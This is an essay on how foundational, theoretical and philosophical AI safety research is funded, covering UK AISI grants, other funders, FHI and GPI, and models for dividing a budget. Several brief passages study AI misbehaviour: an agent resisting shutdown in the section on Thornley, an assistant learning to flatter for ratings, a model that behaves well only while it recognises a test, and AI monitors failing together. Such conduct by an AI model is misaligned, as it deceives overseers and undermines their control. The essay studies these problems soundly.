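| Scientist AI (LawZero) | Machine learning | Experiment |
| Whether models notice that they are being tested (Abdelnabi, Andriushchenko, Geiping) | Machine learning | Experiment |

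The descriptions of the Bergemann, Silverstein and LawZero projects come from UK AISI, and those of the Canadian projects (Jin, Kong, Jiang and Kahn) from Brooks. The other descriptions come from Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, the Toulouse School of Economics's *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026), and the ELLIS Institute Tübingen (2026).

Two of these projects show how much the work varies. Benjamin Van Roy plans a general mathematical model of how training can produce an AI system whose goals pose a catastrophic risk. The result would not depend on any particular product. Bei Jiang wants to estimate failure rates so low that ordinary tests miss them. For example, if a model misbehaves once in ten million conversations, a test of 100,000 conversations has a 99% chance of finding nothing. The statistical work is theoretical, but its purpose is to evaluate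 existing language models.

The sample contains four theoretical projects, two experimental ones and five in between. This is good evidence that the Alignment Project funded theory, including theory by people from outside AI safety. However, the share of purely theoretical projects among all 60 awards could be anywhere between 7% and 88%, depending on the 49 outside the sample. The sample is also biased, because UK AISI chose its three examples to show the range of the portfolio, and some universities publicise grants more readily than others.

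None of the 11 descriptions mentions agent foundations or philosophy. The theory in the sample comes from established disciplines with their own journals and professorships, which makes a team's record easier to judge. Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, for instance, hold named chairs at Yale and MIT. An agent foundations researcher with only a few forum posts would have found the fifth criterion much harder to meet. UK AISI told applicants that approval was less likely without evidence that they had delivered similar work.

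### A second round that has not opened

In February 2026 the British government promised a second round for that summer. By August the promise was gone from the project's website, applications were closed, and the institute thought it unlikely that it would run a similar programme in 2026. It gave no reason. Some of its alignment researchers left to found Resolution, which may have contributed because people like them could act as research sponsors, but nobody has confirmed this.

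The website refers applicants to the institute's other grant programmes. UK AISI's *Grants* describes one of these, the Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025 and offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project. It focuses on security problems such as cyber-attacks and misuse, and proposals should show "clear pathways to impact". For a theorist, the fund is a poor substitute for the Alignment Project, because even its largest grant is less than half the Alignment Project's average.

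### Calls from other funders

Coefficient Giving's calls have become more open to theory. In 2022 it gave $16.6 million to projects on deep learning systems, according to Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*. Limiting the call to deep learning excluded most agent foundations work, though the theory of neural networks could qualify. Surya Ganguli, one of the recipients, also won funding from the Alignment Project.

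Coefficient Giving's 2025 call offered about $40 million across 21 research areas. Most areas involved experiments on language models, but applicants could also propose theoretical work on inductive biases (the tendencies that lead a network to learn one solution rather than another) or conceptual work on the risks from powerful AI. The funder's public grant list does not sort awards by these areas, so it does not show how much went to theory.

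Schmidt Sciences awarded more than $10 million to 27 projects in its first AI safety round, an average of about $370,000 each. The project titles in its *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* suggest that theory was present but not dominant. *Multi-Agent AI Safety via Dynamic Games* and *Formalizing Prompt Injection Defenses* sound at least partly theoretical, while other projects aim to build benchmarks, defend AI agents against attacks or remove harmful capabilities from models.

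Schmidt Sciences' more recent calls leave more room for theory. One, on the science of trustworthy AI, is partly about why training produces the wrong goals. The funder distinguishes misspecification, where the stated objective fails to capture what people want, from underspecification, where several solutions fit the training data and the model learns the wrong one. Suppose developers reward an assistant for high user ratings and it learns to flatter. This is misspecification if honest answers would have earned lower ratings, and underspecification if they would have earned the same ratings as flattery. Theorists would not need to train a large model to study when each problem occurs.

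Another 2026 call, on the safety of many interacting AI agents, offered up to $10 million from several funders. Applicants could ask for up to $300,000, or up to $1 million for larger projects. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* covers test environments, the science of agent networks, infrastructure for agents, and oversight. A game theorist would fit best under agent networks, which includes how groups acquire abilities or become unstable. According to Manifund, no winners had been announced by 1 November 2026 for either call or for a third Schmidt Sciences call on interpretability, though decisions on trustworthy AI and interpretability had been due in the summer.

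Some public programmes have required safety guarantees. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme aims to prove mathematically that an AI system's outputs meet a safety specification. The US National Science Foundation's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, which Open Philanthropy helped to fund, also required strong evidence of safety, but applicants could provide it through mathematics or experiments. A newer American programme, AI Forge, covers interpretability, control, robustness and assurance. Its one-year awards leave little time to develop a new theory, and at about $1.5 million each, they suit a laboratory with staff and equipment better than a single mathematician.

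Two small funders, ILIAD and the Corrigibility Research Fund, address foundational work directly. ILIAD has a rolling call for projects that could "raise the scientific standard of foundational AI alignment", and individuals outside universities can apply. It does not publish grant sizes and may offer advice or contacts instead of money. Its earlier call on ReLU networks is no longer on its website. The Corrigibility Research Fund's second round had a deadline of 31 October 2026.

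### What the success rates measure

Few funders publish both the number of applications and the number of awards. The table shows three that did. For comparison, it includes grantmaking.ai, which ran a general AI safety round.

| Call | Applications | Awards | Success rate | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, first round | 800+ | 60 | 60 ÷ 800 = at most 7.5% | £450,000 |
| Corrigibility Research Fund, first round | 100+ | 8 | 8 ÷ 100 = at most 8% | $16,500 |
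| grantmaking.ai, general round | 581 | 33 | 33 ÷ 581 = 5.7% | $30,303 |

The calls most open to theory seem to have had slightly higher success rates, but the difference is almost no evidence that their funders favoured theory. A success rate depends on the funder's budget and the number of applicants as well as the funder's preferences. The Alignment Project launched with £15 million, which would have paid for 33 projects at its eventual average award, a success rate of about 4%. The extra £12 million nearly doubled that rate without any change in the reviewers' opinion of theory.

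Success rates also depend on whether applications screened out early are counted. Reviewers for grantmaking.ai screened out 143 applications. Without those, its success rate is 33 of 438, or 7.5%, the same as the maximum for the Alignment Project. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives two acceptance rates for the Long-Term Future Fund: 37.4% of all applications, and 50.0% excluding those the managers rejected without a full review. These figures imply that the managers rejected about a quarter of applications without a full review.

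Small grants have become much harder to win, at least in an open round. The Long-Term Future Fund accepted more than a third of applicants in 2022 and early 2023, while grantmaking.ai accepted about one in eighteen in 2026. Some of that difference must come from the applicants, since a new fund with a short form and fast decisions will attract many speculative proposals.

Finding out whether reviewers favour theory would require separate success rates for theoretical and other proposals within the same call, because the same list of winners could reflect a high or low success rate for theory. Suppose that 30 of the Alignment Project's 60 awards were theoretical. If 200 of the 800 applications had been theoretical, their success rate would have been 15%, compared with 5% for the rest. If 600 had been theoretical, their success rate would have been 5%, compared with 15% for the rest. UK AISI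 has the data to calculate these rates, because its form required applicants to choose a priority area, and the areas run roughly from theoretical to empirical.

Even a breakdown by area could mislead. A call that invites economists and complexity theorists may receive a few strong theoretical proposals from senior professors and hundreds of weaker proposals in other areas from people trying to enter machine learning. Theory would then do well because its applicants were more experienced. A fair comparison would also need the reviewers' scores, or at least some measure of the applicants' experience.

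Theoretical projects can win funding in a general round, though perhaps not much, judging by the grantmaking.ai awards. Manifund lists 26 of the 33 awards by title, and those 26 total $797,450. Two are clearly theoretical: $15,000 to rewrite mathematical AI safety research in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and $17,800 for automated, formally verified research on the theory of how neural networks work internally. Together they received 4% of the listed money. Two other titles, on generalisation and on the geometry of a model's internal beliefs, may be partly theoretical, and including them raises the share to 11%. Most of the other projects are experiments, policy work, field-building or biosecurity.

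### The effect of requiring "actionable" research

UK AISI's fourth criterion is the one most likely to count against proposals with no near-term use, and its wording differed between the application guidance and the website. The guidance required outputs to be clear, tangible and in line with the research priorities. A theorem about debate could easily meet that standard, because the priorities included debate. The website required outputs to contribute to real-world applications, policy recommendations, or the development or deployment of safe AI. A theorist could still meet that version by arguing that a theorem helps people develop safe AI, but the argument would be much longer and more speculative. Under both versions, applicants also had to consider the needs of industry or regulators.

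Since a proposal had to pass every criterion, reviewers could reject it for low actionability alone. Suppose each criterion is scored out of 5, with a pass mark of 3. A theoretical proposal scores 5 for relevance, innovation and team, 4 for feasibility and 2 for actionability, for a total of 21. An engineering proposal scores 5 for actionability and 3 on everything else, for a total of 17. The theoretical proposal has the higher total but fails under the institute's rule. How often this happened depends on how strictly reviewers interpreted actionability. The sample includes four theoretical awards, so they did not treat all theory as unactionable.

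The descriptions of those awards suggest that theorists passed review by offering practical tools. Zhijing Jin's project is described as offering provable guarantees and also "concrete tools for policymakers and AI developers". Bergemann and Morris want to give the same groups principled tools for governing AI behaviour. Press officers may have added these phrases, but they may also reflect what reviewers wanted to read. A criterion of this kind favours theory that already has an obvious user, such as mechanism design, the economics of setting rules and incentives, which regulators can apply. A researcher who is still trying to define what it means for an agent to have a goal has no comparably obvious user for the work.

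There is still a good argument for asking the question, because the main doubt about MIRI's theorems was whether they would matter in practice. An applicant who has to describe a path from theorem to use must at least state the assumptions it depends on, and reviewers can check whether those are plausible. The requirement becomes a problem when reviewers also expect the path to be short. The institute said it would consider long-term effects equally, which should have helped. But logical induction, MIRI's most admired result, would have been borderline at best, because its value for AI safety was so uncertain.

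Feasibility may have been as large an obstacle as actionability. UK AISI recommended that most projects last 6 to 24 months and required applicants to describe expected outcomes in advance. It normally paid monthly in arrears, after reports on milestones, and paid in advance only in exceptional cases. A university that can cover a salary in the meantime can manage this. Independent researchers could apply and would usually get a host organisation, but someone still had to cover their living costs until the first payment.

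With prizes for finished work, funders don't have to predict what a theorist will prove. The Corrigibility Research Fund hopes to award more than $60,000 in further prizes of this kind in December 2026. But researchers bear the risk of not winning. Someone with a university salary can take that risk and spend a year on a problem, but an independent theorist needs the money before starting work.

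## Grants, fellowships and institutes for philosophers

Universities pay most philosophers' salaries, and for almost two decades Oxford was the best-known place for philosophical work on AI risk. It housed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) from 2005 to April 2024 and the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) from 2018 to July 2025. Open Philanthropy gave each of them more than $15 million. A lack of money does not explain FHI's closure, since it could not spend a large part of its biggest grant, but GPI's closure is harder to explain.

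### The Future of Humanity Institute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI to study large questions about humanity's future that ordinary departments avoided. James Martin, an IT entrepreneur, paid for the first three years through a new school at Oxford named after him. Sandberg (2024), one of the institute's first researchers, gives the sums below in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*.

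| Funder | Period | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin School | 2006–2012 | £1.3M |
| Oxford Martin School, future technology programme | 2012–2014 | £1.2M |
| Amlin, a reinsurance company | 2013–2016 | £0.9M |
| Private donors | before 2016 | £0.8–1.0M |
| Future of Life Institute | 2015 | $1.8M |
| European Research Council | after 2014 | €2M |
| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | £1.6M |
| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | £13.3M |

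The first four rows add up to about £4.3 million over a decade. Open Philanthropy then gave roughly three and a half times as much in two grants.

In the early years a lack of money limited FHI's research. The institute had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and they took on less relevant subjects to pay the bills. The European Union funded a project on the ethics of human enhancement, and Amlin paid for a study of what happens when all insurers rely on the same flawed catastrophe models. The staff still published a great deal, including 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007. One of them complained that the institute had written the less relevant papers only because private donors gave too little, and that those donors might now hold the papers against it.

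Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) changed that, and Open Philanthropy's money came with few conditions. FHI grew to about 40 staff. In 2018 it started a programme that paid young researchers for two years to work across disciplines, because it found most job applicants too attached to narrow topics. FHI's income overstates what philosophical research received, because its largest team worked on AI governance, others worked on biosecurity, and some researchers ran experiments on AI systems.

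In 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy stopped the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which was part of the faculty, from hiring and raising funds. Researchers on temporary contracts left, and FHI could not replace them, apart from occasional negotiated exceptions. Sandberg says part of the 2018 grant went unspent because the faculty had limited capacity for hiring, and then because of the freeze. According to FHI's closing statement, the faculty decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts.

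The faculty did not publicly explain the freeze, as Daily Nous noted in *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)*. The fullest account, the journalist Tom Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, relies mostly on former staff, who believed that the faculty wanted to stifle their work. They had reason to be frustrated. It once took 308 emails to get a small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. When philanthropists offered to expand an FHI project that forecast the spread of COVID-19, the university's rules made the money too difficult to accept, and the expansion never happened.

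But FHI also made enemies. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former administrator, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 with a letter saying that Bostrom put his own research ahead of the institute's relationship with the university. Bostrom told Ough that Oxford said it closed FHI because the university lacked the operational capacity to manage it.

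In January 2023 a racist email that Bostrom had written in 1996 became public, and the university suspended him while it investigated. In August it concluded that he did not hold racist views, and it later told him that the affair had played no part in FHI's closure. Even if the affair did contribute, it cannot have started FHI's decline, because the hiring freeze began more than two years before the email became public.

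The two sides also disagreed about what counted as good work. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, said that the faculty valued widely cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". Bostrom kept a running score for the institute on a whiteboard but never explained how he worked it out, so it would have been little use to a university deciding whether to keep the group.

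FHI might have survived by leaving Oxford University. Its governance team left in 2021 and became the Centre for the Governance of AI, which is still running. The rest of the senior staff discussed becoming independent, moving to the physics faculty and handing management to a chief executive, but they valued the Oxford name and none of the plans succeeded. Bostrom now says he should have closed FHI himself in 2019 or 2020.

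### The Global Priorities Institute

GPI studied how to do the most good, using philosophy, economics and later psychology. It was a much more conventional academic institute than FHI, and its philosophers published in leading journals such as *Ethics* and *Noûs*. Open Philanthropy made six grants to it.

| Award | Sum | Purpose or term |
|---|---|---|
| February 2018 | $3.11M | Three early-career fellows and two operations staff |
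| April 2020 | $3.30M | More early-career fellows |
| June 2021 | $3.33M | General support over four years |
| 2022 | $2.30M | General support |
| February 2023 | $2.51M | General support |
| October 2023 | $3.08M | Operational costs |

The details of the first two grants come from Open Philanthropy's *Global Priorities Institute* and a later Open Philanthropy page, and the term of the third comes from Good Ventures' *Global Priorities Institute*. The grants total $17.6 million, about $3 million more than MIRI's four general support grants combined.

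Only a small part of this paid for philosophy about AI. The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) lists about 100 philosophy papers among its publications, of which 13 are on risks from AI and nine are on digital minds, meaning AI systems that might be conscious or have interests. The largest group is on the ethics of the long-term future. If the money were divided in proportion to the number of philosophy papers, just under $4 million would have gone to work on AI and digital minds. This estimate is crude and probably too high, because GPI also paid economists and psychologists.

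Some of the AI papers were directly useful to engineers. Elliott Thornley worked on the shutdown problem, which is how to design a capable agent that won't resist being switched off. An agent that prefers to run for longer or shorter has a reason to interfere with the off switch. Thornley proposed agents that have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for equally long. Such an agent could prefer earning $10 in an hour to earning $5 in an hour, but it would have no preference between running for an hour and running for a day. It would therefore have no reason to give up anything to keep the switch from being pressed. Within a few years of making this argument in decision theory, he and several colleagues trained simple simulated agents to behave this way.

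The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) closed at the end of July 2025 and gave no reason in its announcement. The dates are consistent with a shortage of money. Open Philanthropy's last listed grant to GPI was in October 2023, and its four-year grant of June 2021 would have run out just before the closure. Good Ventures had also narrowed its giving in 2024. But GPI had other funders, and Open Philanthropy's grants could pay for work several years ahead, so the lack of later listed grants does not prove that GPI had run out of money.

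The university may have been the obstacle instead. Ough observed in November 2024 that GPI had survived the faculty bureaucracy that FHI had not, but GPI closed nine months later. Without a statement from the university or the funder, neither explanation deserves much confidence. The closure does show that publishing in the right journals was not enough to protect GPI.

GPI's staffing was fragile from the start. Open Philanthropy's first two grants paid for fellows without tenure, who would need to find another job within a few years. GPI's second director, Vivalt, had a permanent post abroad, at the University of Toronto. She wrote in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* that she was taking leave from Toronto and would return in the autumn to teach.

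### Cambridge and Forethought

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which opened in Cambridge in 2016 with Oxford among its partners, was founded with conventional academic funding. The Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that supports research in every discipline, gave it £10 million over ten years. That is less than Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant to FHI, but the commitment was unusually long, and the money came from outside the small circle of AI safety donors. The centre studies the ethics and social effects of today's AI and how people imagine intelligent machines, as well as long-term risk, so philosophical work on AI safety competes there with many other subjects.

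Macrostrategy has moved largely outside universities. Forethought, a research nonprofit in Oxford whose staff include the philosopher William MacAskill, studies how society could get through a rapid transition to highly capable AI, including how a small group might use AI to seize power. Open Philanthropy gave about $349,000 to an earlier organisation with a similar name, the Forethought Foundation, to promote academic research on global priorities. The newer organisation writes mostly for people who make decisions about AI, and it can hire without a university faculty's approval.

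This kind of independence solves FHI's problem with administration, but it makes salaries depend entirely on donors and leaves fewer people outside the organisation who are paid to check the arguments. In 2025, for example, Coefficient Giving wound down its team for comparing catastrophic risks and lost three of its senior conceptual researchers.

### Fellowships and essay prizes

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, brought about a dozen philosophers to the city for seven months and offered each $60,000. At that rate the stipends came to about $720,000, less than a quarter of GPI's first grant. The fellows included Thornley, Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini of Rutgers University and William D'Alessandro. Kirk-Giannini, D'Alessandro and Adam Bales of GPI wrote a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk from AI, which appeared in the journal *Philosophy Compass*.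 Another fellow, Simon Goldstein, later took a post at the University of Hong Kong.

Several fellows already had academic jobs or were close to getting one, so the programme only had to pay them to change subject, and they could keep working on AI after the funding ended. This is probably the cheapest way to increase the amount of philosophy done on AI safety, but it does little for people whose interests make it hard to get a university job. The fellowship's effect is also hard to measure, because philosophers who apply to an AI safety programme might well have written about the subject anyway.

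Essay competitions cost even less. Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest of 2023 paid $225,000 for six essays on when human-level AI might arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. One of the two $50,000 first prizes went to an essay by three economists, who argued that long-term interest rates would be much higher if markets expected AI to transform the economy soon. People who expect to become far richer or to die soon have little reason to save, so borrowers would have to offer them more. The judges looked for essays that could change the funder's own views. This is a clearer standard than most philosophers face, but it requires a funder willing to change its mind.

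A smaller competition in 2024 offered $25,000 for essays on automating wisdom and philosophy. Entrants were asked whether AI systems could help people reason well about questions that have no agreed method, and what would have to happen first. The full $25,000 would pay for only a few months of one person's work, so competitions of this size can find people with good ideas, but someone else has to employ them.

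### Digital minds

Digital minds have attracted more dedicated funding than any other philosophical subject close to AI safety. FHI started a programme on them, led by Robert Long, during its last years. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Long and others published a method for assessing whether an AI system might be conscious. It derives "indicator properties" from each of several scientific theories of consciousness, and researchers can then check a system's architecture for them. Global workspace theory, for instance, holds that a mental state is conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes at once. Its indicators include a workspace with limited capacity whose contents are available to every other part of the system.

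The method does not settle which theory is right, and a system could have every indicator without being conscious. But it gives philosophers, neuroscientists and engineers something to work on together, and funders a kind of project they can describe and assess.

In 2025 Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic and the Navigation Fund opened a joint funding call on digital sentience. It offered fellowships for researchers and for people moving into the field, and grants for projects on how society should respond. Philosophers could apply for any of these without proposing an experiment. Good Ventures, the largest funder, had stopped funding the subject the year before, so the call also gave researchers an alternative.

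This support looks less secure in late 2026. Manifund found that the page for Longview's private digital minds fund no longer worked. The Navigation Fund had removed from its website a plan to give $20 million a year to AI safety, and it seems never to have carried out that plan. Macroscopic still names AI welfare as a priority and makes grants of $100,000 to $15 million, but the only AI programme on its staff page is governance. Private grants could be continuing at the same rate or higher, but a philosopher without contacts at these funders would have no way to know.

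### What a philosopher could apply for in late 2026

Manifund's digest of 1 November 2026 lists no open call specifically for philosophers. These are the more plausible general routes:

| Route | Relevant subjects | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Concentration of power, international agreements, AI's gradual effects on human development | Proposal of one to three pages; first response promised within about 21 days |
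| Lightcone Commons | Any | Second round closes in mid-December |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Any that fits its mission | Speculation Grants, which also secure entry to the next main round |
| BlueDot career transition grants | Moving into full-time AI safety work | Usually $20,000 to $200,000; about 12 days |
| BlueDot rapid grants | Short projects, events and travel | Up to $20,000; about 5 days |
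| Transformative AI Fund | AI governance; a small minority for digital sentience | Rolling, with delays |
| Macroscopic | AI welfare | By email, mostly without reply |

BlueDot is the fastest of these, but its 1,276 recorded grants average only about $7,200, which could pay for a workshop or a month of writing. The career transition grants are better suited to philosophers who want to leave a university post for AI safety work than to those who want to study AI safety within a department.

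Two programmes suit philosophers less well than their philosophical branding suggests. Schmidt Sciences funds humanities scholars through its Humanities and AI Virtual Institute, mostly to use AI in fields such as history and archaeology rather than to study the philosophy of AI. The Cosmos Institute, founded in 2024, supports philosophical work on how AI affects human autonomy and the search for truth. However, its small grants mainly go to people who build software around these ideas, so a philosopher who only wants to write would probably need a collaborator.

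### Wei Dai's case for neglected problems

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early proposal for digital money, has argued for years on the forum LessWrong that this kind of work is dangerously neglected. His argument starts from the point that some safety problems are harder than others for people outside the field to understand. The head of an AI company can see why releasing a model that deceives its users is a bad idea, but it is much harder to explain why the company should worry about an AI with a mistaken theory of ethics or an unsound way of making decisions.

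Dai infers that companies and governments will hold back an AI system until the problems they understand are solved, but will not wait for the ones they don't understand. If so, work on the well-understood problems could do harm by bringing the release forward. For example, if the understood problems need four more years of work and the philosophical ones need ten, a company that waits only for the understood problems will release its system with six years of philosophical work left. If a donor doubles the number of people working on the understood problems and they finish in two years, the company will release it with eight years of philosophical work left.

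He also argues that AI safety cannot avoid philosophy. A system that advises billions of people or acts for them will have to take positions on what is good for them, how to treat other minds and how to reason about very unlikely outcomes. Philosophers have not agreed on any of these after centuries of work. They also disagree about what makes a philosophical argument good, so developers have no reliable way to train an AI to produce good ones. Developers can reward correct proofs in mathematics, but in philosophy they would mostly be rewarding arguments that people find persuasive, and a very capable system could become persuasive without being right.

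Dai's argument works only to the extent that companies delay releases because of unsolved problems, and critics can challenge that claim. If competition decides when a company releases its next model, solving an understood problem makes the model safer without speeding up its release. Unsolved problems sometimes cause delays, but nobody has measured how often, and a donor would need at least a rough estimate before treating work on deception or control as harmful.

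A second reply is that people can postpone the philosophy. If developers build AI systems that stay under human control and do nothing irreversible, humanity can take as long as it likes to work out ethics, perhaps with AI help. This seems to me the stronger objection in principle, but it depends on conditions nobody can guarantee. Rival companies and states would have to leave the big decisions open, and the AI helpers would have to be trustworthy on the subjects where people find it hardest to check their work.

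Funding a few dozen more philosophers is unlikely to settle the basic questions of ethics before companies build much more capable systems, since thousands of professional philosophers have not settled them already. But Dai thinks it is valuable just to make such problems understandable to the people who decide about AI, which is a realistic goal for a small number of philosophers. The history of digital minds gives this view some support, because the subject attracted its own fellowships after researchers had found a way to explain it to scientists and donors. Growing public interest in chatbots may have mattered as much, however.

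### Money, posts and standards

FHI was short of money in its first decade, but from 2018 it had more than it could spend and lacked the freedom to hire. An AI safety donor can't easily fix that with another grant. Former staff told Ough that when FHI asked Open Philanthropy to press the university's leadership for more autonomy, the request was badly received.

Donors could endow permanent posts instead of funding temporary ones, but permanent posts are expensive. If a philosopher costs £100,000 a year and an endowment can safely pay out 4% a year, one post needs £2.5 million. FHI's £13.3 million would have endowed five posts, compared with the 40 or so staff it had at its peak. A donor who expects transformative AI within a few years has little reason to fund a post for fifty years. Short grants make sense for that donor, even though they leave young philosophers looking for another job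 soon after they have learned the subject.

Disagreement about standards makes the shortage of posts worse. A philosophy hiring committee can judge whether a paper advances a debate in philosophy journals, but a grantmaker wants to know whether it will change how someone builds or governs AI, and has no established way to find out. A candidate may have to satisfy both, because the grant pays for the post and the faculty makes the appointment. FHI noticed this early on, when faculty members on its appointment panels wanted research they could recognise as academic philosophy. A philosopher with a permanent job doesn't have to satisfy either, which may be why paying established academics to spend seven months on AI safety looks like better value than founding another institute.

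## Arguments about dividing a budget, and studies that test them

A donor who funds philosophical work on AI safety could instead spend the money on testing models or drafting a law. The arguments for each choice rest on assumptions about who else will pay, how much time is left and how researchers find their mistakes. Economists have tested some of these assumptions in medical research, where public records link hundreds of thousands of grants to later papers and patents.

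### Arguments for foundational work

The economists Richard Nelson (1959) and Kenneth Arrow (1962) made the classic argument that private companies do less basic research than would be good for society. A company pays for research only if it expects to earn the money back, and basic discoveries are hard to profit from because competitors can use them too. Governments or philanthropists should therefore make up the difference. Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, gives this as a good reason for taxpayers to fund most of the world's basic research.

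The premises fit foundational AI safety research well, and they fit policy work at least as well. A theorem about when an honest debater wins helps every AI company, including those that paid nothing for it. A company might gain something from that theorem, but a law that forces it to admit inspectors may cost it money, so it has even less reason to pay for independent work on the law. The argument is therefore mainly a reason for donors not to fund applied research that companies would do anyway, such as making a model follow instructions more reliably, and it is little help in choosing between theory and policy. Neglect also doesn't prove that research is valuable, since companies neglect research that nobody will ever use.

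Another argument is that some problems need years of sequential thought. Suppose a problem has six steps that take a year each, and each must be finished before the next can start. Sixty researchers would need six years, the same as one researcher. If developers need the answer before they build very capable AI, a donor should pay a few people to start now, because hiring sixty people once the need is obvious would be too late.

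This argument only works if enough time remains. With ten years left, someone who starts now will finish the six steps, but someone who starts in five years will not. With three years left, nobody will finish them. The argument was therefore a better reason to fund MIRI in 2013 than it is to fund a similar programme today, unless very capable AI is further away than many funders fear or AI can shorten the steps. It is also hard to know in advance whether a problem is sequential, because one of the sixty researchers might find a route that skips half the steps.

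Foundational researchers also doubt that the results of experiments on today's models will carry over to later ones. Suppose a developer tests for deception by giving a model a chance to lie when nobody seems to be watching. The test works only if the model doesn't recognise it as a test. A more capable model might recognise it and behave well until it is over, so the method would fail without warning when developers needed it most. If one failure of such a model could be irreversible, developers could not rely on trial and error. On this view, part of the budget should pay for results that do not depend on the limitations of current models.

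Theory can also fail to carry over to new kinds of systems, as much of MIRI's apparently did when companies turned to neural networks. An experiment on a current language model at least studies the kind of system that companies are extending. How much this weakens the case for theory depends on what the theory assumes. A theorem about all networks trained by today's standard methods is more likely to stay relevant than one about an ideal agent with unlimited computing power.

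### Arguments for applied research and policy work

The main argument for applied research is that experiments let researchers correct errors they cannot detect through theory. Researchers can find out whether a proof's assumptions are true only by observation, and they can observe only current models.

For example, suppose two monitoring systems each miss 1% of an AI agent's dangerous actions. A theorist who assumes that their mistakes are independent calculates that they will both miss one action in 10,000. But if both learned from the same data, they may miss the same 1%, which is a hundred times as many. Rechecking the algebra would not reveal this mistake, but running both systems on the same thousand dangerous actions probably would.

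A theorist can reply that the experiment reveals only the errors that show up with current models. Two monitors that make different errors today might still fail together against a more capable agent. The experimenters also needed some theory to know that independence was worth testing. But this reply supports programmes that combine proofs and experiments, as Resolution's does, much more than it supports theory alone.

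People who favour policy work often say that chances to influence rules are brief. Lawmakers may settle the details of a bill within weeks, perhaps after a scandal, and then leave them alone for years. Advice that arrives after the details are settled is nearly worthless, and good advice needs staff who already know the subject. They therefore argue that donors should pay for those staff before the opportunity comes.

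However, rules that pass early can lock in mistakes, and a law can't require a safety test that nobody has invented. Some chances to pass a law also come back, because a new incident gives lawmakers another reason to act. The argument is therefore most convincing for rules whose technical content already exists, such as a duty to report serious incidents.

Policy work can also matter to a donor who thinks the hardest problems are technical, because a technical answer reduces risk only if developers use it. Suppose there is a 30% chance that someone finds a reliable way to control very capable AI, and a 20% chance that developers would adopt it. If these are independent, the chance of both is 6%. A policy programme that doubles the chance of adoption to 40% raises the total to 12%, as does a research programme that doubles the chance of finding a method to 60%. The donor should therefore fund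 whichever programme can raise the probability it affects by the larger proportion for the same money.

This argument is much weaker if companies would adopt the method without a law, for example because it makes their products more reliable. Adoption is then already likely, so there is more to gain from research. If the chance of finding a method is close to zero, rules about adoption also achieve little. Policy can then help mainly by slowing or stopping AI development, which MIRI now wants.

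### A simple model of timing

All these arguments could be right at once. How much weight each deserves depends largely on when transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. A simple model makes the effect of timing explicit:

value of a project = chance that transformative AI has not arrived before the project pays off × value if it pays off in time

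Suppose, for illustration, that policy work takes one year to pay off and has a 95% chance of doing so in time. Foundational work takes eight years, and its chance is 15% if AI comes fast and 80% if AI comes slowly. Nobody has measured these numbers.

The two projects are equally good when 0.95 times the value of the policy work equals the value of the foundational work multiplied by 0.15 if AI comes fast, or by 0.80 if it comes slowly. To deserve the same money, foundational work must therefore be worth about 6.3 times as much as policy work in the fast case (0.95 ÷ 0.15) and about 1.2 times as much in the slow case (0.95 ÷ 0.80). These values have to include the risk of failure, so a theory with a 10% chance of working must be ten times as useful, if it works, to match one that is certain to work.

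Most donors don't know which case they are in. A donor who thinks the two are equally likely should average the chances that foundational work will be in time, which gives 47.5%. Foundational work must then be worth twice as much as policy work. Averaging the multiples, 6.3 and 1.2, would give almost four times, which is too high because it gives too much weight to the case in which foundational work would probably be late.

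The inputs cover only two points, giving the chance that transformative AI has arrived after one year and after eight, so comparing them with real forecasts requires another assumption. If the yearly chance of arrival is constant after the first year, it is about 23% in the fast case and 2.4% in the slow one. The total chance that transformative AI has arrived then passes 50% after about three and a half years in the fast case, in 2030, and after about 27 years in the slow one.

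The forecasts that matter most for funding are closer to the fast case, but they are vague. Coefficient Giving wrote in September 2026 that transformative AI might arrive within the next few years, and Resolution said much the same about superintelligence in July, but neither gave a probability. The chance of transformative AI within four years is 57% in the fast case and 12% in the slow one, and a careful person might say that it "may" happen in either case. MIRI's 2023 staff poll, which had a median of about 2032 for human-level AI, falls between the two. Except for the team focused on short timelines, Coefficient Giving's AI teams hedge across arrival dates, which makes sense if the multiple could be anywhere from 1.2 to 6.3.

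The result depends as much on the eight years as on the forecast. If AI speeds up foundational research, the result changes a lot in the fast case and hardly at all in the slow one. The table keeps policy work at one year and 95%.

| Time until foundational work pays off | In time if AI comes fast | Value needed, relative to policy | In time if AI comes slowly | Value needed, relative to policy |
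|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 15% | 6.3 times | 80% | 1.2 times |
| 4 years | 43% | 2.2 times | 88% | 1.1 times |
| 2 years | 73% | 1.3 times | 93% | 1.0 times |

However, the AI systems that help theorists also help the companies that build AI. Suppose theory and AI development both go twice as fast. Foundational work then takes four years, but those four years contain as much AI progress as eight did before, so its chance of being in time is still 15% in the fast case. A legislature still needs its year, which now contains two years' worth of AI progress, so the chance that policy work is in time falls from 95% to 73%. Foundational work must then be worth 4.9 times as much as policy work. The case for foundational work improves much more if theory speeds up more than AI development does.

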